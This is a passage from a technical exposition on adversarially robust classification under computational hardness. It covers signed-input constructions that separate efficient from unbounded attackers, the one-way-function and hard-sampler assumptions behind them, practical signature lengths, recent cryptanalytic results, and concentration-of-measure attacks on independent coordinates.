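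The same attack works on the rejecting construction in general. Suppose the base task has $d$-bit inputs and two equally common labels. With a budget of $d + \ell(n)$, an unbounded attacker can replace $x$ with a random input of the other class and sign it as above. The result is no different from an untouched input of that class, so the same bound holds for every classifier. Theorem 8 keeps $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, so $d + \ell(n)$ eventually falls far below $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$.

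Gluch and colleagues' summary is therefore true of the rejecting construction at this larger budget, at least for two balanced classes, although neither paper proves it. In the task with 10,001 equal bits, the attack needs up to 10,385 flips. The 8,192-bit codeword is too short to separate efficient from unbounded attackers at that budget, but a 110,000-bit codeword with the same error rate would protect against efficient attackers up to 11,000 flips.

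The table below compares the four signed tasks, assuming that the key's codeword is long enough to protect against efficient attackers at the stated budgets. In the third row, $m$ is the length of the message's codeword.

| Signed task | Budget | One classifier | Every learner | Every classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-answering construction | $\ell(n)$ to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ | true | false | false |
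| 10,001 equal bits | 385 to 819 | true | false | false |
| Pseudorandom function | $1+\ell(n)$ to $m/8$ | true | true | false |
| Label bit | $1+\ell(n)$ to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ | true | true | true |

### How the winning rule changes the answer

The attack on the label-bit task succeeds under the original-label rule, which Garg and colleagues use, but not under the error-region rule. If the true label is always the value of the label bit, the changed input has the true label $1-y$, so a classifier that outputs $1-y$ is correct. The signature is also unnecessary under the error-region rule, since a classifier that outputs the label bit never errs.

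Under the error-region rule, an unbounded attacker cannot defeat every classifier for any task in which each possible input has one true label. Let $c$ be the function that assigns these labels. Used as a classifier, $c$ is correct on every input an attacker could submit, so its adversarial risk is zero at every budget. It may be infeasible to learn or compute $c$, but a claim about every classifier still includes it.

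The weaker claims can still hold under the new rule. In the task with the pseudorandom function, the codeword and $k$ determine the true label, and flipping the first bit doesn't change it. In the task with 10,001 equal bits, the true label is the majority bit, so a classifier that reads only the first bit is wrong under both rules after that bit is flipped.

For the always-answering construction, the answer depends on how we choose to label inputs that mix valid and invalid copies, because untouched inputs never do. If one valid copy makes the true label 1, $h_n$ is the true labelling and can't be fooled. If the majority decides, the true label stays 0 despite the forged copy, and $h_n$ is wrong.

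The right rule for the label-bit task depends on what the label describes. If the bit records whether a bank approved a payment, changing it doesn't change what the bank decided, so a forged approval is deceptive even though it looks exactly like a genuine one. The original-label rule correctly counts this as an attack. If the label only describes what is written in the message, changing the bit also changes the correct label, so there is no deception.

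### Signed messages and list decoding

A coding scheme from 2005 provides another separation. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues have the sender sign each message before encoding it. The receiver, who knows the verification key, uses list decoding, which returns a short list of possible messages when there are too many errors to identify a single one, and keeps the candidates with valid signatures. Each message also contains a counter, so the receiver can choose the newest candidate if an attacker has inserted an old signed message. This recovers the message at any fixed error rate below 1/2 against efficient attackers, whereas the limit against unbounded attackers is 1/4 for binary codes, unless the codewords are exponentially longer than the messages. A classifier can apply any base classifier to the recovered message, so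 it never has to reject an input.

At error rates above 1/4, an unbounded attacker can defeat every classifier that must answer. (This application to classifiers is not in the paper.) The attacker signs a message of the other class with the same counter, encodes it, and picks one of the two bits at random wherever the two codewords differ. In a typical code they differ in about half their positions, so the attack flips about a quarter of the bits. The result does not show which message was the original, and with two equally common labels any answer is wrong half the time. Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev point out in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World* that the scheme's guarantee fails if the attacker has seen a later codeword. The game of Garg and colleagues lets the attacker draw fresh examples, so the scheme needs some protection that the game lacks. Grossman,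 Holmgren and Yogev's own scheme needs neither a secret key nor a counter, but for binary codes it works only up to an error rate of 1/4, which ordinary codes can already approach against unbounded attackers.

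## Which hardness assumptions are needed, and which are enough?

Both constructions need an unforgeable signature scheme to resist efficient attackers. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme, and therefore a separation. In the other direction, Garg and colleagues prove that if a separation exists, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average. This may be a weaker condition than the existence of one-way functions.

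### One-way functions are enough

A function $f$ is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every polynomial-time algorithm $A$,

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow \{0,1\}^k}\big[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

$A$ succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as $x$. The inputs are random, so almost every case must be hard.

Lamport's scheme turns any one-way function into a one-time signature scheme. Rompel's 1990 paper, *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, supplied the last step in proving that any one-way function also yields a scheme whose keys can sign many messages. *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* describes the proof's two steps. Naor and Yung built signatures from hash functions that compress messages so that an attacker who has committed to one message can't find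 a second with the same hash. Rompel then built these hash functions from arbitrary one-way functions. According to the later paper, nobody had yet published a complete proof of Rompel's step.

Secure signatures require one-way functions, which is the "necessary" part of Rompel's title. In any unforgeable scheme, the function that maps the random bits used in key generation to the verification key must be one-way. Anyone who could invert it would obtain random bits that produce the same verification key, along with a signing key that works for it, and could then sign anything.

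The rejecting construction needs only Lamport's one-time signatures, because each fresh key signs one image. If the image has $d$ bits and $f$ maps $k$ bits to $k$ bits, a signature takes $dk$ bits and a verification key takes $2dk$. The base task stays fixed as $n$ grows, so $d$ does too. Rompel's theorem matters for a fixed key and for base tasks whose inputs grow with $n$, where hashing keeps the signatures short.

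The always-answering construction can use a one-way function $f$ instead of signatures, although Garg and colleagues do not mention this. Each input contains an encoding of $v = f(r)$, where $r$ is a random $k$-bit string, and $n$ copies of another string. If the label is 1, the copied string is $r$. If the label is 0, it is a random string that $f$ does not map to $v$. The classifier decodes $v$ and answers 1 if $f$ maps at least one of the copies to $v$. The proof of Theorem 14 carries over, with an inverse of $v$ in place of a forged signature and $k$ in place of $\ell(n)$.

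### Shorter signatures need stronger assumptions

The separation is widest when signatures are short, because the unbounded attacker has to replace a signature. But a signature of $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$, is too short, because an efficient attacker can try all $n^c$ candidates.

Garg and colleagues ask for signatures of polylogarithmic length, meaning at most a fixed power of $\log n$. The underlying one-way function must then take inputs of about $k = (\log_2 n)^c$ bits and still resist attackers whose size is polynomial in $n$. The ordinary definition promises only that inversion takes more than polynomial time in $k$. A function that takes $k^{\log_2 k}$ steps to invert is one-way, but with $k = (\log_2 n)^3$ that is

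$$k^{\log_2 k} = 2^{(3 \log_2 \log_2 n)^2},$$

which is less than $n$ once $n$ is large. An efficient attacker could therefore forge signatures. For this reason, Garg and colleagues assume exponentially hard one-way functions, for which inversion takes time $2^{ck}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

A somewhat weaker assumption would be enough (this argument and the next two are not in their paper). Suppose inversion takes time $2^{k^{\epsilon}}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. If we choose $k = (\log_2 n)^c$ with $c > 1/\epsilon$, inversion takes time $2^{(\log_2 n)^{c\epsilon}}$. Since $c\epsilon > 1$, this grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, and signature length is still polylogarithmic.

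The difference matters because OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to a footnote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. The hypothesis held that deciding whether a formula with $N$ variables and three terms per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in $N$. The refutation does not rule out exponentially hard one-way functions in general, because a formula that expresses "$f$ maps this input to $v$" needs roughly one variable per gate in the circuit for $f$. If the circuit has $k^2$ gates, an algorithm slightly faster than $2^{k^2}$ may still be far slower than trying all $2^k$ inputs. To rule out the weaker assumption for every $\epsilon$, a general algorithm would have to run much faster, in time $2^{N^{o(1)}}$.

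Even ordinary one-way functions give a wide separation if the signatures may be somewhat longer. Pick any constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1. By Rompel's theorem, there is a scheme whose signatures and verification keys have at most $k^c$ bits for some constant $c$. Set $k = \lfloor n^{\delta/c} \rfloor$, so that

$$\ell(n) \le k^c \le n^{\delta}.$$

The verification key also has at most $n^\delta$ bits, and zeros can pad it to the length the code expects. An attacker of size polynomial in $n$ is also polynomial in $k$, because $n$ is at most about $k^{c/\delta}$. Its chance of forging is therefore negligible in $k$, and also in $n$, since $k^{-m}$ is about $n^{-m\delta/c}$. The proof of Theorem 8 then works unchanged. Efficient attackers gain only a negligible advantage with a budget of $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$, while unbounded attackers need a budget of only $b + n^{\delta}$. With $\delta =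 0.1$, making the codeword 1,024 times longer multiplies the first budget by 1,024 but only doubles the $n^\delta$ term in the second.

### A separation implies hard problems in NP

Theorem 18 of the 2019 paper shows that no separation of this kind can exist without computational hardness. It assumes a polynomial-time learner $L$ that meets five conditions:

1. $L$ has adversarial risk at most $\alpha$, up to a negligible amount, against efficient attackers with budget $b$.
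2. It has adversarial risk at least $\beta$ against unbounded attackers with the same budget.
3. The gap $\varepsilon = \beta - \alpha$ is at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$.
4. A polynomial-time algorithm can sample from the task's distribution.
5. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether two inputs are within distance $b$ of each other.

A separation that meets the five conditions implies that a hard sampler for NP exists. This is a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs Boolean formulas, almost all of them satisfiable, for which every polynomial-size circuit finds a satisfying assignment with only negligible probability. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find these assignments, so an unconditional proof of such a separation would also prove that P ≠ NP.

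The proof begins by using the security game to build a sampler of formulas. The sampler draws training examples, runs $L$ to get a classifier $h$, and draws a test example $(x, y)$. It then writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some $x'$ within distance $b$ of $x$ has $h(x') \ne y$. Such a formula exists because a polynomial-time algorithm can check both properties, and the Cook–Levin theorem converts any such check into a formula. If the classifier may reject, the formula must also require that $h$ does not reject a changed input. Garg and colleagues leave out this condition, but it is just as easy to check.

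A satisfying assignment contains a successful adversarial example. The formula is therefore satisfiable with probability at least $\beta$, but an efficient algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with probability at most about $\alpha$. In the signed digit task, the first probability was at least 62% and the second was about 1.5% for budgets inside the window.

A hard sampler needs probabilities close to 1 and 0 instead of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The proof first combines $n/\varepsilon^2$ independent formulas into one that is satisfiable if at least a fraction $\tau = (\alpha + \beta)/2$ of them are satisfiable. With the digit figures, $\tau$ is about 32%. Among 1,000 formulas, at least 620 or so are satisfiable, well above the 318 required. An efficient attacker that treats them separately solves about 15. In general, the combined formula is unsatisfiable with probability at most $e^{-n/4}$.

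An efficient algorithm might do better by attacking all the formulas together, so the proof needs a reduction. Suppose an algorithm solves the combined formula with probability greater than $1 - \varepsilon/3$. To solve a single given formula, place it at a random position among freshly sampled ones and run the algorithm. It can't tell which formula was given, so it solves that one with probability at least

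$$\tau - \frac{\varepsilon}{3} \ge \alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{3} = \alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{6}.$$

This contradicts the first condition, so every efficient algorithm fails on the combined formula with probability at least about $\varepsilon/3$.

The last step requires a solution to many independent combined formulas at once. Nearly all such collections are still satisfiable, but by a standard amplification theorem, efficient algorithms solve them with only negligible probability. (As printed, the paper's version of that theorem assumes that efficient algorithms solve a single formula with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof needs the version in which they fail with at least that probability, which is also a standard result.)

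### Why the proof does not produce a one-way function

A hard sampler produces difficult problems, but not necessarily their solutions. With a one-way function, anyone can choose $x$, publish $f(x)$, and keep $x$ as a solution that nobody else can feasibly find. Cryptography depends on being able to generate a problem together with its solution, as when a signer generates a signing key together with its verification key.

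If the sampler could output each formula with a satisfying assignment, the function from its random bits to the formula would be one-way, because anyone who inverted it could rerun the sampler on the recovered bits and get a satisfying assignment. In the proof of Theorem 18, the sampler has only $h$, $x$ and $y$, so recovering its random bits reveals how it trained the classifier and drew the example but doesn't locate an adversarial example.

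Garg and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of separation always yields one-way functions. The following argument, which is not in their paper, shows that this question is equivalent to whether every hard sampler yields one-way functions.

Suppose a hard sampler outputs formulas with at most $v$ variables. Each example consists of $n$ copies of a random label $y$, then $v$ zeros, then an encoding of a sampled formula $\varphi$. The classifier takes the majority of the copies and decodes $\varphi$. It outputs the opposite of the majority bit if the middle $v$ bits satisfy $\varphi$, and the majority bit otherwise.

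On untouched inputs, the string of zeros satisfies $\varphi$ with only negligible probability, since otherwise it would be an easy solution. An attacker with a budget of $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ can change neither the majority nor the decoded formula, and wins only if the middle string satisfies $\varphi$. An efficient attacker can't find such a string, but an unbounded attacker can find one and write it into the middle with at most $v$ flips. Running the sampler with a small power of $n$ as its parameter keeps $v$ below $n^{\delta}$, as in the argument for ordinary one-way functions.

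This classifier is deliberately weak, and one that outputs the majority bit resists all attackers. But Theorem 18 concerns only the given learner, so this task meets its conditions. Hard samplers and separations of this kind therefore imply each other, and a general method for extracting one-way functions from such separations would also extract them from every hard sampler. The argument doesn't cover tasks on which unbounded attackers defeat every efficient learner or every classifier, and those may require stronger assumptions.

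In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo named five possible worlds according to which kinds of hardness exist. They show where the two conditions differ:

| World | What holds there | Separation under the conditions of Theorem 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy | Impossible |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Impossible |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Possible if a hard sampler exists |
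| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Possible with signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Possible with signatures |

Signatures exist in Minicrypt, even though they have public keys, because they follow from one-way functions. Barak and Mahmoody (2010) point out in *Lower Bounds on Signatures From Symmetric Primitives* that theorists therefore group them with private-key encryption and authentication codes, which follow from the same assumption. Applied cryptographers usually group them with public-key encryption, because practical signature schemes rely on structured problems from number theory or lattices.

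### How long the signatures are in practice

The signature and key lengths in the worked example are those of BLS, a scheme based on elliptic curves, in its variant with short signatures. Other schemes need much longer codewords to give a separation. If the code corrects 10% of errors and the nearest mislabelled image is 12 flips away, the codeword length $n$ must satisfy

$$0.1\,n \ge 12 + \ell, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge 10\,(12 + \ell).$$

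The table applies this formula to five schemes. Ed25519 also uses elliptic curves. ML-DSA-44, which relies on lattices, and SLH-DSA-128s, which relies only on hash functions, are standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed to withstand quantum computers. The Lamport row assumes that the signer hashes the image to 256 bits and uses 256-bit secret strings. All lengths are in bits, and the whole input includes the 784-bit image.

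| Scheme | Signature | Verification key | Shortest codeword | Whole input | A quantum computer would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 384 | 768 | 3,960 | 5,128 | yes |
| Ed25519 | 512 | 256 | 5,240 | 6,536 | yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 19,360 | 10,496 | 193,720 | 213,864 | no known way |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 62,848 | 256 | 628,600 | 692,232 | no known way |
| Lamport | 65,536 | 131,072 | 655,480 | 721,800 | no known way |

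At these minimum lengths, Theorem 8 guarantees a separation at only one budget. The signature determines the codeword's length in every row, so Ed25519 needs a longer codeword than BLS even though its key is shorter. The codeword must also encode the key, and these lengths leave enough room. Codes that correct errors in 10% of positions can reach rates of at least 0.28, and the highest rate needed here is 0.20, for Lamport. Codes with fast decoding algorithms may need to be longer.

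Signatures that rely only on hash functions also take more computation. Barak and Mahmoody model the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can query. They prove that if key generation, signing and verification together make $q$ queries, an attacker can break a one-time scheme with about $2^q$ queries, provided the messages have at least $q$ bits. A scheme that forces attackers to make $2^{128}$ queries must therefore evaluate the hash function roughly 128 times or more, while an authentication code needs only one or two evaluations. Structured problems allow shorter signatures and less computation, but their structure also gives attackers more to exploit.

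### What a broken scheme does to the separation

If an efficient attacker could sign any message under a given verification key and find an image that the classifier mislabels, it could do everything the unbounded attacker does. On the digit task, efficient attackers with a budget of 396 would then win at least 62% of the time, and the signatures would only raise the budget an attack needs. A separation would remain only if mislabelled images were hard to find.

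Forging a signature on one new message, even a meaningless one, breaks a scheme's unforgeability, but it fools the classifier only if the message is a mislabelled image close to the original. The number of signatures an attack needs also matters, because each key in the rejecting construction signs only once.

A large quantum computer would cause the more serious kind of break. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). It also computes discrete logarithms, so it can recover signing keys for BLS and Ed25519. Shor's algorithm therefore eliminates these two schemes' separation on the digit task if "efficient" includes quantum computation, but not if it covers only ordinary circuits.

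RSA signatures, which rely on the difficulty of factoring, have been attacked without a quantum computer. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the work needed to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes four billion queries. The attack fails against fresh keys if the key holder has to answer those queries.

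Factoring works even against fresh keys. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes how an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number in September with idle graphics processors. Someone who factors a key can sign any image under it. Factoring a fixed key once defeats the classifier on every input, whereas fresh keys force the attacker to factor a new one for each input, which can make a computationally demanding attack pointless.

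A signature scheme can also fail while the problem behind it stays hard. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that in September, researchers forged signatures without factoring the key, using a method that is practical for 1,024-bit keys. The proof of Theorem 8 assumes that signatures are unforgeable, so it fails in this case even if factoring is hard. Lamport's scheme avoids this weakness because its security proof turns every efficient forger into an algorithm that inverts the one-way function.

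Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers that was then a candidate for standardisation by NIST. The attack, which an Anthropic researcher developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview, recovers signing keys and halves the scheme's effective key size. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest test version from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, and that the designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. No system in use relied on HAWK, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

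In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices on which ML-DSA is based. It does not break ML-DSA. CIRG estimated that attacking ML-DSA-44 with it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is useful only when the lattice's structured blocks are extremely large, while standardised schemes use blocks of size 256 to 1,024.

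The lattice result affects how short signatures can be in theory. If the number of blocks stays fixed and their size $m$ grows, the attack takes time $m^{O(\log m)}$. CIRG's assessment does not apply this to the two signature lengths discussed earlier, but the calculation is short. For signatures of $n^{\delta}$ bits, $m$ is a power of $n$, so the attack takes more than polynomial time and the separation remains. For polylogarithmic signatures, $m$ is a power of $\log n$, and the running time eventually falls below $n$. An efficient quantum attacker could then forge signatures, so there would be no separation. ML-DSA grows by adding blocks of a fixed size, and the attack is much less effective against that kind of growth.

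Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so it leaves open whether BLS or Ed25519 is among them. It says that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

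CIRG encourages designers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematical problems. A signed task can also combine schemes, although CIRG doesn't discuss classifiers. Each example carries two signatures on the image, and the classifier rejects the input unless both are valid. An attacker who submits a changed image must forge both signatures, so the guarantee holds as long as either scheme is secure. Combining BLS with ML-DSA-44 raises the minimum codeword length by 2%, from 193,720 bits to 197,560. An unbounded attacker can still forge both signatures, with a budget of at most 19,756 flips.

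## Which kinds of perturbation allow a separation, and which rule it out?

Even with a strong signature scheme, a separation depends on what the attacker may change. The attacker needs a budget large enough to write a forged signature into the input but too small to replace the verification key. With Hamming distance, both conditions hold for budgets from $b + \ell(n)$ to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$. Other limits on the attacker lead to different requirements. For one large class of tasks, an efficient attack rules out a separation except at small budgets.

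### The requirement in general form

The proof of Theorem 8 needs a limit on the budget only to protect the key, so the theorem extends to other restrictions on the attacker, although Garg and colleagues do not spell this out. For each signed input $z = (x, \sigma, c)$, let $N(z)$ be the set of strings that the attacker may submit in place of $z$. The rejecting construction has adversarial risk at most $\alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n)$ against efficient attackers and at least $\beta$ against unbounded ones if two conditions hold:

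1. The third part of every string in $N(z)$ still decodes to the original key.
2. With probability at least $\beta$, $N(z)$ contains a string $(x', \sigma', c)$ in which $h$ mislabels $x'$ and $\sigma'$ is a valid signature on $x'$.

If the attacker may change the image but not the signature, a separation requires a mislabelled image on which the old signature is still valid. With Lamport's scheme, such an image almost never exists. The strings in the signature would have to match verification-key entries for other bit values, but two random inputs of a one-way function have the same output with only negligible probability. Unbounded attackers therefore do no better than efficient ones, so there is no separation.

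Hashing changes this. Garg and colleagues note that a signer can keep signatures short by hashing the message first, and any two images with the same hash share their valid signatures. A 784-bit image has about $2^{86}$ neighbours within 12 flips, too few for one of them to be likely to share its 256-bit hash. Within 50 flips it has about $2^{264}$, so if the hash behaves like a random function, roughly 300 of them share it. If the classifier mislabels one of these, an unbounded attacker can find it and submit it with the old signature. For an efficient attacker, finding such an image would amount to forgery. (These figures are not from the paper.)

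At the other extreme, an attacker who may replace the whole input can substitute a fresh example that the classifier labels as something other than $y$. This attack takes little computation and works against every classifier that gives at least two labels with noticeable probability. So no task has a useful separation when the perturbation is unlimited, even if its inputs carry signatures.

A signature scheme can also tolerate small changes to the message. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that still pass verification after a small adversarial change. Such a scheme would stop a single flipped pixel from causing a rejection, but it would also let small attacks through. If it accepts every image within $t$ flips of the signed one, only an image farther away counts as a forgery, and the proof of Theorem 8 gives

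$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \mathrm{AdvRisk}_t(h) + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

This bound, which is not in either paper, reduces to the original when $t = 0$. For the digit classifier that attacks fooled with a median of 11 changed pixels, a tolerance of 11 would raise the first term from 1.5% to at least about 50%. The tolerance is useful only at distances where the classifier is already robust.

### When the coordinates are independent

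A year before they published the signature constructions with two co-authors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found a reason to doubt that computational hardness could help at all. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, they studied inputs whose $n$ coordinates are independent, such as $n$ coin tosses or $n$ separately drawn real numbers. They measured distance by the number of changed coordinates and used the error-region rule, under which the attacker wins if the classifier is wrong about the changed input.

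Suppose the classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of untouched inputs. Their theorem gives a polynomial-time attack that raises the error to any chosen $\rho < 1$ and changes on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln \frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. If $\mu$ is constant, this is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, a vanishing fraction of the input. The attacker needs to query the classifier and the true labelling, and to draw samples from the input distribution, but it doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

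Mathematicians already knew from concentration of measure that, in a space with $n$ independent coordinates, almost every point can be moved into any given set of constant probability by changing at most about $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates. If a classifier errs on such a set, almost every input has an adversarial example nearby. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved a computational version, in which an efficient algorithm finds the nearby point.

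### How the attack finds an error

The attack goes through the coordinates from first to last. At each step it estimates the chance that the input will end up in the error region if the coordinates so far keep their current values and the remaining ones are random. To do so, it fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counts how often the classifier errs. With a threshold $\tau$, it treats each coordinate as follows:

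- If some value would raise the chance of an error by at least $\tau$, the attack writes in the best value it has found.
- If no value would do that, but the current one lowers the chance by at least $\tau$, the attack again writes in the best value.
- Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone.

For example, suppose each input is four fair coin tosses and the classifier errs whenever at least three are 1. The initial chance of an error is 5/16. The attack starts from the input 0101 with a threshold of 0.1. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the chance to 1/2, so the attack flips it. The second bit is already 1, which brings the chance to 3/4. Setting the third bit to 1 makes an error certain, so the attack flips that bit too and ends with 1111 after two flips.

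The number of changes stays small because each one gains roughly $\tau$ and a probability can't exceed 1. The attack therefore makes at most about $1/\tau$ changes on average. The coordinates it leaves alone can lower the chance of an error, but each of them moves it by less than $\tau$, and on average they do not lower it. Their combined effect resembles a random walk, which drifts by about $\tau\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ steps. The attack fails only if this drift uses up the initial chance $\mu$, and

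$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le e^{-\mu^2/(2n\tau^2)}$$

if the estimates are exact. A threshold somewhat below $\mu/\sqrt{n}$ makes failure unlikely and leads to a number of changes proportional to $\sqrt{n}/\mu$.

The attack runs in polynomial time, but the running time that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody derive grows as $n^{12}$, so it is too slow to run as written on an input with thousands of coordinates. Their theorem rules out a proof that every polynomial-time attacker fails, but it doesn't show that such classifiers are easy to fool in practice.

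### Sharper bounds

The first attack also needs a fairly high initial error $\mu$. If $\mu$ is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the bound exceeds $n$ and is trivial. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this limitation by measuring gains as ratios. Their attack changes a coordinate if doing so multiplies the chance of an error by at least $e^\lambda$, or if keeping the current value would multiply it by at most $e^{-\lambda}$.

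To count the changes, they follow the logarithm of the chance of an error, which starts at $\ln \mu$ and ends at 0. Each change adds at least $\lambda$, and the $n$ coordinates together lose at most $n\lambda^2/2$ on average. If $K$ is the number of changes, then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K] \le \ln\frac{1}{\mu} + \frac{n\lambda^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[K] \le \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\mu)}$$

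for the best choice of $\lambda$. With exact estimates this attack never fails, because it never accepts a value that would reduce the chance of an error to zero. An actual attacker can't measure very small probabilities by sampling, so the efficient version gives up when the estimate falls too low. Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens.

An attack with a budget of $O(\sqrt{n\ln(1/\mu\delta)})$ succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ and runs in time polynomial in $n/(\mu\delta)$. This budget matches the best possible existence result up to a constant factor, and the attack works whenever the initial error is at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$.

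Suppose an input has a million independent coordinates and the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. To raise the error to 99%, an attack needs at most about 460,000 changes on average under the first bound, nearly half of the input, and at most about 3,035 under the second. The corresponding worst-case bound implies that the attack needs at most 6,070 changes at least 99% of the time, ignoring errors in the estimates.

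Etesami and colleagues also show that some simpler attacks can't replace this one. An attacker that learns about the error region only from queries, and tests only inputs within its budget, needs exponentially many queries. The same is true if it chooses all its queries in advance. Their attack succeeds because it tests inputs far from the original, with all later coordinates redrawn, and uses the answers to choose a few changes. A defender who tests a classifier by sampling the neighbourhood of each input could therefore miss errors that an efficient attacker can find.

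Giving changes to some coordinates more weight does not stop the attack either. Etesami and colleagues let each coordinate $i$ have a weight $a_i$, with $\sum_i a_i^2 = n$, and obtain the same bound for the total weight of the changed coordinates.

### Small budgets remain open to a separation

These theorems rule out a separation at budgets of order $\sqrt{n}$ and above, up to logarithmic factors. The following example, which is in neither paper, shows that a separation is still possible at smaller budgets when the coordinates are independent.

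An input consists of $k+1$ blocks of $m$ bits, where $m$ is odd, and a string $u$ of $k$ bits. All the bits are independent fair coin tosses. The majority bits of the first $k$ blocks form a string $v$, and the majority bit of the last block is the true label $y$. Let $F$ be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that is a bijection on $k$-bit strings. The classifier outputs $y$ unless $F(u) = v$, when it outputs the opposite label.

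An unbounded attacker inverts $F$ at $v$ and writes the result over $u$. This takes at most $k$ flips and always works. An efficient attacker with the same budget has to invert $F$ or change the majority in some block. The second option requires a block whose vote was decided by a margin of at most $k$ flips, which has probability at most $1.6k/\sqrt{m}$ for each block. Therefore

$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \frac{1.6\,k(k+1)}{\sqrt{m}} + \mathrm{negl}(k).$$

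If $m$ is about $k^6$, the right-hand side is about $1.6/k$, which tends to zero. The input length $n$ is about $k^7$ bits, so the budget of $k$ flips is about $n^{1/7}$, far below $\sqrt{n}$.

This classifier almost never errs on untouched inputs, but efficient and unbounded attackers would still differ if it had a constant error rate. If we add two more blocks and let the classifier also err whenever both of their majority bits are 1, it errs on a quarter of inputs, as the theorem requires. With $k$ flips, efficient attackers then win only slightly more than a quarter of the time, while unbounded ones still always win. With a budget somewhat above $\sqrt{n}$, efficient attackers can make both majority bits 1.

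The classifier is deliberately weak, as in some earlier examples, and a classifier that always outputs $y$ would resist both kinds of attacker at this budget most of the time. The example therefore shows only that the theorems don't exclude a separation for one particular classifier.

### Why signed inputs escape the theorem

The attack fills in the remaining coordinates at random, which relies on the coordinates being independent. In a signed input, however, the signature depends on the image and the key. If the attack changes a pixel and draws the signature independently of that change, verification almost always fails, so the estimates cannot guide the attack.

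Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent coordinates, provided that the attacker can sample each coordinate from its correct distribution given all the earlier ones. But in this version the attacker intervenes while the input is being generated, and the later coordinates depend on each change. Someone who alters a pixel before the signer signs the image gets a valid signature without forging anything, and this counts as a single change. In the security game, the attacker receives a finished input, and every bit that differs from it counts as a change.

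What the attacker would need to do depends on the order of the coordinates, though neither paper works through this case. If the order is key, image, signature, sampling the signature means signing a changed image under a given key, which is forgery. If the image and signature come before the key, sampling can be easy. With Lamport's scheme, the attacker picks random strings as the signature, applies the one-way function to them to get part of the verification key, and fills in the rest by applying the function to fresh random strings. But the new key's codeword differs from the old key's in thousands of positions.

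Under the error-region rule, the always-answering task escapes the attack for a second reason. Its classifier has zero risk, so the attack has no initial error to amplify. Zero risk would not be enough under the original-label rule, which Garg and colleagues use. The attacker could target the inputs to which the classifier gives the other label, a set with probability 1/2. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remark that their attack extends to cases where the attacker only has to change the prediction. Under the original-label rule, the task therefore relies on the dependence between its coordinates for protection.

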